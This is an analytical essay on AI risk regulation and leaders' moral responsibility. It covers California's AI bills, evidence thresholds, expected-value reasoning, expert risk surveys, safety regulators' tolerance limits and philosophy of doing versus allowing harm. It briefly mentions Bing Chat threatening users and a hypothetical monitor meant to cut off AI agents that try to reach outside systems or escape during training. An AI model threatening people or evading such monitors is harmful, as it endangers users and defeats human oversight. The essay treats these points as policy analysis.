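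According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom announced that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a science-based analysis of the most advanced models. The resulting report came out in June 2025, and that September, exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement. Unlike most such requests, Newsom's request for more evidence had a named group to carry it out and led to a decision. However, California went without even the narrower rules for another year, and it is not obvious that those rules needed a year of study.

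Li was also one of 17 researchers who called for "evidence-based AI policy" in a 2024 article. They wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. This position is reasonable and leaves room for cheaper, less binding measures on weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues, who argue for rules that produce evidence, partly agree. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as registering a model or reporting incidents, sooner.

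SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. The safety plans were mostly process rules, while liability for harm could have changed what companies dared to release. It would have been consistent for Newsom to require stronger evidence for accepting the liability than for accepting the plans. Casper and colleagues also answer his complaint about expensive models. They concede that training cost is a poor guide to danger, but argue that a company wrongly caught by a process rule only does some unnecessary paperwork.

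The larger disagreement is about who controls the evidence. Microsoft's Bing Chat, released in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it arose, so outside researchers learned little. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the documents in court. They also note that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties do not make the argument wrong, but companies should not benefit from a lack of evidence when they can withhold it.

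A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings. Years of AI use without mass deaths are evidence that models like those already in use are safe, but much weaker evidence that models with new capabilities will be.

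Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote the book and newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither a record of similar events nor a tested theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider their numbers little more than personal hunches. A good record of forecasting elections or wars does not help much, they argue, because nobody can check a forecaster's skill at predicting events that almost never happen. They also think a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They still favoured policies that would be worth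 having even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that their principle of legitimacy would invalidate many existing laws. Regulators have long acted on dangers they could estimate only roughly, such as pandemics and climate change. Where a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends maximin. He also thinks forecasters can make rough estimates if they break the danger into steps. They can estimate the chance that somebody builds an AI more capable than people by looking at the fields where AI already outperforms us, and the chance that it is misaligned by looking at systems that have already pursued the wrong goals. For the chance that such an AI would then wipe out humanity, they can look at what people and invasive species have done to other animals. Multiplying the three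 gives an estimate of the overall risk.

Suppose a forecaster can say only that each step has a chance of between 10% and 50%, given the steps before it. The chance that all three steps happen is then between 0.1% and 12.5%, so the highest estimate is 125 times the lowest. That range is too wide for a fine calculation, but it is hard to justify treating the chance as zero, and even 0.1% may be enough for a cheap measure. Tokson's version of maximin also requires a rough estimate, because someone must judge that the risk is more than trivial.

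Tokson weakened his case by writing that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, about 38% to 51% did so, depending on how the question was worded. For one of the questions, half the respondents gave a figure of 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticised the survey's framing. This sensitivity to wording supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about precision, but it hardly suggests that the experts are unconcerned.

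### Matching the proof to the measure

Narayanan, Kapoor and Casper would probably all agree that a legislature needs less proof to require an incident report than to ban a technology. The reason is that a measure is worth taking, on average, when the chance that the danger is real is greater than the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The results below assume that acting would prevent a loss of 800, as in the earlier worked example. The AI measures are only rough illustrations of each level of cost.

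| Cost of the measure | Possible AI measure | Break-even chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident reports | 0.125% |
| 10 | Outside audits | 1.25% |
| 50 | A postponed release | 6.25% |
| 200 | A long halt to training | 25% |

On these figures, someone who thinks the danger has a 5% chance of being real should support the audits and oppose the halt, and those positions are consistent. Whether the chance is 2% or 20% affects the case for postponing the release but not the case for the audits.

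A measure that can be undone also requires less evidence. Suppose the measure that costs 50 spreads its cost evenly over five years, and the first year will reveal whether the danger is real. If it is not, the government can drop the measure after spending 10, so the break-even chance falls from 6.25% to about 1.3%. A law with an expiry date can therefore be reasonable on evidence too weak to support a permanent one, provided that legislators let it lapse if the danger is not real.

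The quality of the evidence matters in a similar way. A 5% estimate from careful tests and a 5% guess count the same in the calculation, but the guess is more likely to change next year. People who have only guesses should therefore prefer measures that are easy to reverse and measures that will produce better estimates.

### Very small chances of enormous harm

Expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, can give strange results when the outcome is enormous. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, considered an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected death toll is 8,000, which seems a lot for a single product. It rises to 10 billion if we also count the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future, a conservative figure Häggström takes from Bostrom. With still larger population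 estimates, even a chance of one in 10^30 can outweigh almost anything else, and Häggström remarks that nobody who took such calculations literally could cross a street.

Philosophers call this result fanaticism. A fanatical decision-maker would give up any certain benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of something vastly better, or to avoid a tiny chance of something vastly worse. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object that people who reason this way about AI will always put speculative disasters ahead of present harms such as human rights violations. They add that the probabilities come from polling experts about unprecedented events, so the mathematics only looks rigorous.

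It is hard to avoid fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate this in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (2024) with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That looks like a good trade, and so does each later trade, which again multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10^21 of giving an unimaginably long life.

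Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion can either refuse one of the trades, which means turning down a tenfold gain to avoid a very slight loss of probability, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Hayden Wilkinson argued in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) that we should accept the fanatical conclusion because the alternatives are worse. People who reject it may find, for example, that their choice between two charities depends on how well life went in an ancient civilisation that neither charity can affect.

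Bradley Monton's "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019) proposes that people ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Monton put his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when the Comte de Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy middle-aged man would die within the day.

Any threshold can be evaded by dividing a risk until each piece falls below it. A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years is about a one in 35,000 chance on any given day, so someone who applied Buffon's rule daily would ignore it for the whole decade. Evading Monton's rule would take slices of about a microsecond. Slices that thin are unrealistic, but AI companies do make decisions one release at a time. Häggström warns that if a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable for one model, the same reasoning applies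 to its successor and to every competitor's model. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Keeping the total chance at 2% over 35 releases would require a limit of about 0.06% for each.

Any threshold should therefore apply to the whole course of action, not to its parts. For AI, that means somebody has to add up the risk across companies and years, which no single company can do by examining its own next model.

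These puzzles matter less for AI policy than the amount written about them suggests. Most published estimates of catastrophic AI risk range from tenths of a per cent to tens of per cent, far above any threshold below which philosophers have seriously proposed ignoring a risk. Müller and Spielkamp treat even a 1% chance as raising these puzzles, yet people routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely. The worry about fanaticism is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on trillions of future people. Häggström himself has come to think it unnecessary to invoke those people, since the eight billion now alive are enough to make the case.

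### What the experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare the risks. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

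The specialists rated 24 kinds of risk, with each person rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. Assuming companies and governments carried on as before, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

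The specialists answered again, assuming that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The two highest figures each fell to 12%, and the figure for a competitive race between developers fell from about 17% to 7%. None of the 24 figures fell below 5%.

A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, so these figures are far from estimates of extinction risk. The probabilities for the 18 risks should not be added together, because the risks overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. The panel consisted of people who study AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes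 than people with a good forecasting record.

Ezra Karger and colleagues measured that difference in a 2022 forecasting tournament. They asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Specialists put the chance of this by 2100 at 12%, while "superforecasters", people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, put it at about 2%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that accuracy on ordinary questions shows little about accuracy on this one, which is a reason to doubt the lower figure as well as the higher.

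The most useful result of the Delphi study may be the difference between its two scenarios. The specialists thought affordable measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points. Even if that catastrophe did only the minimum $100 billion of damage, the reduction would be worth $10 billion. If they overestimated the effect tenfold, it would still be worth $1 billion, enough to pay for many audits. They were not rating particular measures, though, and each may have imagined a different set.

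### How much risk do regulators tolerate elsewhere?

Saeri and colleagues write that many systems of risk governance would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces and industrial sites, gives specific limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE generally regards a yearly chance of death as intolerable above one in 1,000 for workers and above one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a chance below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever runs the site must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

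Those limits protect individuals and work badly for rare disasters, so HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if the chance is above one in 5,000 a year. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing ten million people by 2050. Any one person's chance of dying this way is about one in two million a year, which HSE would regard as broadly acceptable. But the chance of the disaster itself is about one in 2,400 a year, about twice the guideline's limit, and it would kill 200,000 times as many people as an accident with 50 deaths.

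The superforecasters' estimate also exceeds the limit. A 2% chance by 2100 is about one in 3,900 a year, and the event would kill at least 800 million people. So a government that applied HSE's guideline to AI could call the risk intolerable without first deciding whether the specialists or the superforecasters were right.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. HSE wrote its guideline for single industrial sites, where engineers can often use records of valve and tank failures, while the AI figures are opinions about a whole industry. Society may also accept more risk for a technology that could bring very large benefits. But postponing cheap measures would still be hard to justify under the rules for HSE's middle band, because even a company that believed its risk was well below the upper limit would have to adopt every safeguard whose cost was not grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

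In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of whom had served in the US government, between April and July 2026. They asked how large a chance of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than ten million people before 2050. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% put it at 5% or more.

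The institute emphasised that 61% judged the risk to be at or above their own limit. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, and it includes the 16% whose two answers fell in the same range, which leaves unclear which was higher. Another 45%, or about 25 people, gave an estimate clearly above their limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional contacts, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and they warn that the sample may overrepresent people who worry about the subject. Still, the respondents have worked in the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, and many of them think their country is running too high a risk.

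### Risk imposed without consent

HSE's limit for the public is ten times as strict as its limit for workers, who have accepted the job and are paid for it. Häggström thinks consent matters even more for AI. He imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström writes that Altman, unlike the driver, has asked very few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

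Under medical ethics, a patient may refuse any treatment. Häggström accepts that this rule cannot simply be extended to AI. If everyone on Earth had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has also argued that an arrangement without a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström would settle for democratic consent, given in elections where AI risk was a leading issue and voters understood it. That standard is demanding, but it would still allow American voters to approve a risk that falls mostly on people in other countries.

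Caution can also harm people without their consent, such as a patient who dies waiting for a medicine that AI would have discovered. But most people think that exposing someone to a new danger needs a stronger justification than delaying a benefit to them.

Without a public decision, developers have to choose a limit themselves, and thoughtful people choose very different ones. In 1942, colleagues of the physicist Arthur Compton on the atomic bomb project wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By the novelist Pearl Buck's later account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in 2023 that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI, more than 6,000 times Compton's figure, since AI might also save us from other dangers. Häggström put the current risk in double-digit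 percentages and argued that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, but he did not name a limit.

His demand resembles the strong precautionary principle and raises the same question of how much proof is enough. A legislature could answer it by setting a maximum risk for the whole industry, as HSE did for accidents, and requiring each developer to justify its share. If each company follows its own limit instead, the company with the highest limit largely determines the risk for everyone else.

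## When is a leader to blame for not acting?

People don't deserve blame for most of the useful things they fail to do. A person is usually to blame for not acting only if they had a duty to act, had the power to act, knew about the danger (or were at fault for not knowing), and had no adequate excuse.

Two hypothetical leaders illustrate these conditions. A technology minister has a draft bill that would require outside audits of the most capable AI models. She has told parliament that AI could cause a catastrophe, and her scientific adviser puts the chance at a few per cent. She shelves the bill for a year because the timetable is full. The chief executive of an AI company has signed a public statement about the same danger. His safety team has built a monitor that would cut off AI agents if they tried to reach outside systems during training. Installing it would pause training for three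 weeks, so he continues training without it and postpones the installation until the current run ends in four months.

### Applying the four conditions

The minister's duty comes from her office. She accepted the job of protecting the public in this field, and other people leave it to her. Parliament's time is limited, so she doesn't have to pass every useful bill, but she must give a serious risk a fair hearing. The chief executive owes the duties of his office mainly to the company. He also owes a duty to the public, because his company is creating the danger. A builder who digs a hole in a pavement must put a barrier round it, even though nobody hired him to look after pedestrians.

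He can order the monitor tomorrow. The minister can introduce her bill but can't make parliament pass it, so she may be to blame for not trying but not for losing the vote. She can also do smaller things without parliament, such as asking companies to accept voluntary audits. A leader who lacks the power to take the best measure can still be to blame for neglecting a weaker one.

Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. Suppose the chief executive's agents cause a disaster in a way nobody at the company had imagined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), some philosophers would blame him only if he had foreseen harm of exactly that kind, while others think it is enough that he believed somebody might be harmed. The looser standard seems better suited to AI, because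 under the strict one a leader who kept his fears vague would be harder to blame than one who studied the danger carefully.

A full timetable is a good excuse for the minister if an epidemic filled it, but not if a bill to rename a government agency did. The chief executive can point to three weeks of lost training, but he has to weigh that against four months of extra risk. He would have a better case if the monitor were unreliable and his team expected to finish a better one next month. He may also say that his competitors would not have stopped, but that concerns how much of the responsibility they share. A crowded session may excuse the minister this year, but if she offers the same excuse next year, people can fairly ask why she didn't make room.

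### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. If they are right, the minister may have a partial defence that the chief executive lacks.

Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that leads to the harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains. A person does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and allows harm by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it or by failing to stop it. Foot thought the difference mattered because our rights against interference are generally stronger than our rights to be helped.

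Warren Quinn, who devised the self-torturer puzzle, gave a deeper reason to think that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. He argued in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) that if other people could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would belong to the community, which could use it as it liked.

Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, deny that doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it. James Rachels argued against the distinction in 1975 with two stories. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own young cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels inferred that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He thought that when real killings are worse, the reason is something else,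 such as a crueller motive.

Shelly Kagan also criticized the distinction, but he doubted this inference. A factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still matter in another, because moral factors need not simply add up. Kagan's own objection was that nobody had found a satisfactory way to draw the line. One proposal is that you merely allow a harm if it would have happened had you never existed. Kagan imagined a king who refuses to feed his penniless younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. The proposal therefore implies that the king killed his brother, when he plainly only let him die.

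Quinn's reply to stories like Rachels's is more useful for judging leaders. He argued that the distinction affects how strong a reason a person needs, but need not affect how much blame they deserve when they have no good reason. The police need less justification than your neighbour to enter your home without permission, but if they break in for no good reason, they act at least as badly as the neighbour would. Similarly, the minister may need a weaker reason to shelve her bill than the chief executive needs to run his agents without a monitor, but if neither has a good reason, they could be equally to blame.

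The minister also can't say that the danger had nothing to do with her. Jonathan Bennett, another critic of the distinction, thought it was a muddle to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as a claim of no involvement. He suggested that doing harm usually seems worse than allowing it because doing harm is usually easier to avoid. On his view, the minister's defence depends largely on how hard it would have been to find time for the bill.

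### Is a developer inactive?

When critics accuse an AI company of inaction, they usually mean that it has failed to adopt a safeguard. But a chief executive who postpones a safeguard is also running the training that makes it necessary, so in Foot's terms he started the dangerous sequence and is keeping it going.

Quinn described a case that closely resembles the chief executive's. You are on a train, on your way to rescue some drowning people, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run on so that you can reach the people in the water. Quinn thought that you kill the person on the track, even though you haven't moved, because the train is acting as your agent and taking you where you want to go. A training run can likewise continue for weeks without further action from the chief executive, who also had it built and started it. He may hope that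 the finished model will cure diseases, but that doesn't distinguish him from Quinn's passenger, who also had a good purpose.

Quinn made an exception for a passenger who lets the train keep going for some other reason and wouldn't mind if somebody else stopped it. An executive who publicly asks governments to slow the whole industry can't claim this exception, because he keeps the training run going in order to get the model.

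The comparison is imperfect because the train will certainly kill, while the training run only might. That uncertainty affects how serious the wrong is, but a poisoner whose dose has a one-in-five chance of failing still kills the victim if it works, and has still put them in danger if it fails. Fiona Woollard has also argued that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that society has yet to settle.

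A legislature that never votes on a safety bill fails to prevent harm that others may cause, so "inaction" describes it fairly well. The word is less apt for a senator who blocks a colleague's bill, because the senator has done something. The philosopher Matthew Hanser would still class this as preventing people from being saved, which he thinks is usually no worse than allowing harm. A president who revokes a safeguard, as Trump did in January 2025, removes an obstacle to harm. Foot would say the president allowed any harm that followed, whereas Quinn would say the president did it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place such cases between doing and allowing harm, and would expect a leader to sacrifice more to avoid removing a safeguard than to put up a new one.

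Creating a danger also brings duties that last after the act is over. Jason Hanna discusses a person who poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the victim, who will drink from it this afternoon. If she can either give the warning or save five strangers from drowning, Hanna thinks she must give the warning. But she may not run over an unconscious person in the road to deliver it in time, even if five people are about to drink the poison. Similarly, a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a model it has already released should fix the fault before it spends the same staff and money on doing more good elsewhere. But it may not harm others to fix it. The minister, who released nothing, may weigh AI against hospitals and flood defences more freely.

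### Experiments on omission bias

The belief that harmful omissions are less bad than harmful acts may be sound, or it may be a habit we apply too widely. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to prefer a harmful omission to an act that does the same harm or less.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, had about 20 people imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu, but its side effects could kill. The subjects gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child, or support a law requiring vaccination. Someone who only wanted fewer children to die would accept any rate up to 9 in 10,000. The average answers were about 5.5 for their own child and 5.8 for the law. When the deaths among vaccinated children came from flu that the vaccine had failed to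 prevent, the subjects accepted about 7.

Ritov and Baron also tested the effect of missing information. They told the subjects that only 1% of children were susceptible to the deadly side effects, and that no test could identify them. This didn't change the average child's risk, yet the limit for vaccinating one's own child fell to about 4.4. People seem to hold back when they notice that they lack a relevant fact, even if they have no way to obtain it. A legislator who refuses to act until somebody can identify which AI model will prove dangerous may be making the same mistake.

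Individuals vary a good deal around these averages. Ritov and Baron report that most of their subjects showed no omission bias, and that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite bias. Evidence of omission bias in some members of the public is therefore not enough to assume that ministers and chief executives are prone to it.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed whether the vaccination studies showed an omission bias. Critics have objected that people hold strong views about vaccines and that the questions required participants to weigh unfamiliar probabilities. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, avoided both problems by using 313 American participants to repeat a simpler experiment from 1991. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's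 salad dressing. In some versions he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it. Each participant read only one version.

Participants who read that the player had recommended the dressing judged him more harshly than those who read that he had stayed silent. Across this story and a second one, about a witness to a car accident, ratings of immorality and responsibility differed by 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person judging the act would be harsher than a random person judging the omission about 61% to 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Many participants still judged the silent player severely.

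*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations between responses to action and inaction (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. There was some evidence that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

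Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference arises mainly because people see omissions as less of a cause of the harm. A minister may therefore escape blame after an AI disaster because voters don't think of her as one of its causes. But her position could lead voters to blame her more. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, which Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) describe, people blamed a superior much more than an employee for the same harmful act.

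*The omission strategy* proposes that people choose not to act partly because others will judge them less harshly for it. If so, a minister who has decided against a bill has a personal reason to let it lapse rather than reject it in public.

These experiments can't show whether the leniency is a mistake. Ritov and Baron call it a bias because they think the distinction is irrelevant once knowledge and intention are equal, but Quinn would call some of it good judgement. Still, the experiments are a reason to be careful with our intuitions. Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that people's moral views influence whether they describe conduct as doing or allowing. People may therefore be too quick to say that an AI company is doing harm, rather than allowing it, if they already dislike the company, and too slow if they admire it.

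### What the leader knew

Recklessness means knowingly disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk. Courts have their own versions of both ideas. Morally, the chief executive is reckless if he has read his safety team's warning and postpones the monitor without a good reason. He is at most negligent if it never occurred to him to ask whether his agents could reach outside systems.

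Recklessness usually deserves more blame than negligence, because a reckless person has seen the danger to others and put something else first. A leader who acknowledges a risk can therefore no longer claim to be merely negligent. But knowingly taking a risk isn't reckless if there are good reasons for it, as a surgeon often has for performing a dangerous operation.

The philosopher Huw Price would apply the word "reckless" more widely. Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before we have to take it seriously. He criticised an editorial in the journal *Nature* that had contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with serious discussion of AI's actual risks. He thought this was "little short of reckless" for a journal without the expertise to rule the danger out. The criticism would also apply to a minister who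 dismissed such warnings without asking how likely she was to be wrong, though "negligent" would be the better word if she sincerely saw no danger. Price's principle requires only that she investigate the risk and doesn't specify which measure she should adopt.

Some leaders avoid finding out about a risk. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and Thomas Aquinas called it "affected ignorance", meaning that a person chooses not to know so as to have an excuse. A chief executive would be guilty of it if he didn't want to know whether his company's AI agents could escape and so told his staff not to test for it. Not knowing the result would hardly excuse him, because he knew enough about the risk to avoid the test.

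Ignorance more often comes from carelessness. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what they do later is wrong. If a doctor harms a patient because she neglected to read a journal article about a treatment's side effects, we can trace her fault back to that neglect. But she isn't to blame if a nurse accidentally threw the journal away before she saw it. Similarly, the minister could be innocent if an official had removed the warning from her briefing, unless she had made it clear that she didn't want bad news. Most philosophers think culpable ignorance is not a full excuse, although Smith has questioned this.

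An argument by Gideon Rosen would make blame much rarer. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999) presented it as a neglected case for scepticism about moral responsibility, and Rosen developed it in a 2004 paper. He argues that if you do wrong out of ignorance, you are to blame only if you are to blame for the ignorance. That requires an earlier wrong, such as failing to inform yourself. If you didn't realise that this failure was wrong, you are to blame for it only if you are to blame for that ignorance too, and so on back. You can therefore be to blame only if at some point you did what you knew you ought not to do. Rosen applies this to ignorance of right and wrong as well as ignorance of facts. He adds that we can almost never be confident that someone knowingly did wrong, because people are so good at persuading themselves that what they are doing is acceptable.

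FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, gives the example of Eric Poehlman, who committed scientific fraud at the University of Vermont. Poehlman told a court that altering his data had come to seem right because the people in his laboratory depended on grants for their salaries. A chief executive could sincerely say much the same about his staff and investors.

But FitzPatrick rejects Rosen's conclusion. He thinks we often do know that we are acting against our own judgement, and that feeling guilty at the time is good evidence of it. More importantly, he denies that people must have knowingly done wrong to be blameworthy. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his methods are acceptable and dismisses anyone who disagrees. FitzPatrick thinks Potter is to blame for his moral ignorance if he could reasonably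 have been expected to correct it, given his abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. An educated businessman would never rely on one firm with an interest in the answer for his market analysis, so Potter should have seen that his moral opinions needed outside criticism too.

Neil Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect people to correct vices they don't recognise. This is persuasive about someone who has never met another point of view, but much less so about the head of an AI company, who constantly hears from critics and would never let the finance department be the only auditor of its own accounts. If he lets his own staff be the only judges of whether a model is safe, he seems to be blameworthy under FitzPatrick's test.

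Leaders who have acknowledged the risk already know the most important facts. Any ignorance they still have is a mistaken belief that delay is justified. Rosen would excuse them if they held that belief sincerely and it didn't result from something they had earlier done knowing it was wrong. But Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who realises an act may well be wrong can be to blame for going ahead, even if the uncertainty is nobody's fault. A chief executive who has warned of human extinction presumably realises that training without the monitor may be wrong.

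FitzPatrick allows for honest mistakes. Some moral questions are so hard, or depend on facts so difficult to establish, that careful people can disagree without any of them being to blame. Whether to halt all training of the most capable models is probably one of those questions at present. It is much easier to decide whether to spend three weeks installing a monitor that already exists.

### Right choices that look wrong afterwards

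In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but troublesome skin complaint. She can give him one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

Jill should obviously prescribe drug A. Yet she knows that it isn't the best drug for John, because either B or C would cure him. If later research shows that B was the cure, John might wish he had taken it, but he could not fairly blame Jill.

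The earlier example, in which a danger has a 10% chance of being real, can have the same structure. Suppose that, besides the moderate measure that costs 10, the leader could choose a full halt, which costs 60 and prevents the whole loss.

| Choice | Loss if the danger is not real | Loss if it is real | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Moderate measure | 10 | 210 | 30 |
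| Full halt | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The moderate measure is the best choice on the evidence, but it is certain to look wrong later. If the danger isn't real, critics will say the leader wasted 10. If it is real, they will say a halt would have saved another 150. Neither criticism shows that she chose badly, and people tend to judge decisions too much by how they turned out. The table also shows that a leader can't defend inaction with the familiar excuse that a safeguard might prove unnecessary, because she could know that and still be wrong to refuse it.

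Jill is blameless partly because she had studied the literature. If she could have found out which drug was the cure with a cheap, quick test, she would have been wrong not to run it. Some utilitarians accept that people can't work out which act will have the best results, and recommend maximising expected value instead. The philosopher Fred Feldman, who uses Jill's case in a paper on utilitarianism, argues that this doesn't make their theory any more practical. A minister can't work out exact expected values for an AI bill, but she can compare rough ones, and often that is enough to rule out doing nothing.

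### Does blame punish candour?

If knowledge increases blame, leaders have a reason to keep quiet about what they know. A chief executive who publishes his company's risk estimates gives critics evidence to use against him, while a rival who never commissions any can claim to have been unaware. Blaming people who admit a risk might lead to fewer warnings and less research.

There is some evidence for this worry from product safety. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave car accident cases to almost 500 jury-eligible people. They imposed punitive damages more often when the company had systematically compared the risks with the costs of reducing them. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, was not surprised, given the public anger at Ford over the Pinto. Ford had compared the costs and benefits of an $11 safety alteration to the car and decided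 against it.

These mock jurors may have objected more to the decision than to the honesty. In the cases where Viscusi thought juries were unfair, the company had studied a safety improvement and then declined to make it, which can easily look like putting a price on customers' lives. The penalty is real, but in a later study in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi found that the awards varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

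Viscusi himself thinks liability should depend on the company's decision about risk and cost, not on whether it analysed them. The same is true of moral blame. A leader who discloses a risk and then delays has done nothing wrong if there are good reasons to wait. If there are none, the leader deserves blame for the delay, which the disclosure only brought to our attention.

A rival who stays silent shouldn't escape blame either. Suppose two chief executives have seen the same test results and postponed the same safeguard, but only one of them told the public. The silent one is more to blame, because he has the same duty and knowledge and has also kept regulators, customers and other companies from protecting themselves. A leader who is silent because he refused to run the tests is wilfully blind. After so many public warnings, the head of a leading AI company who never looked into the danger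 would be culpably ignorant on FitzPatrick's test.

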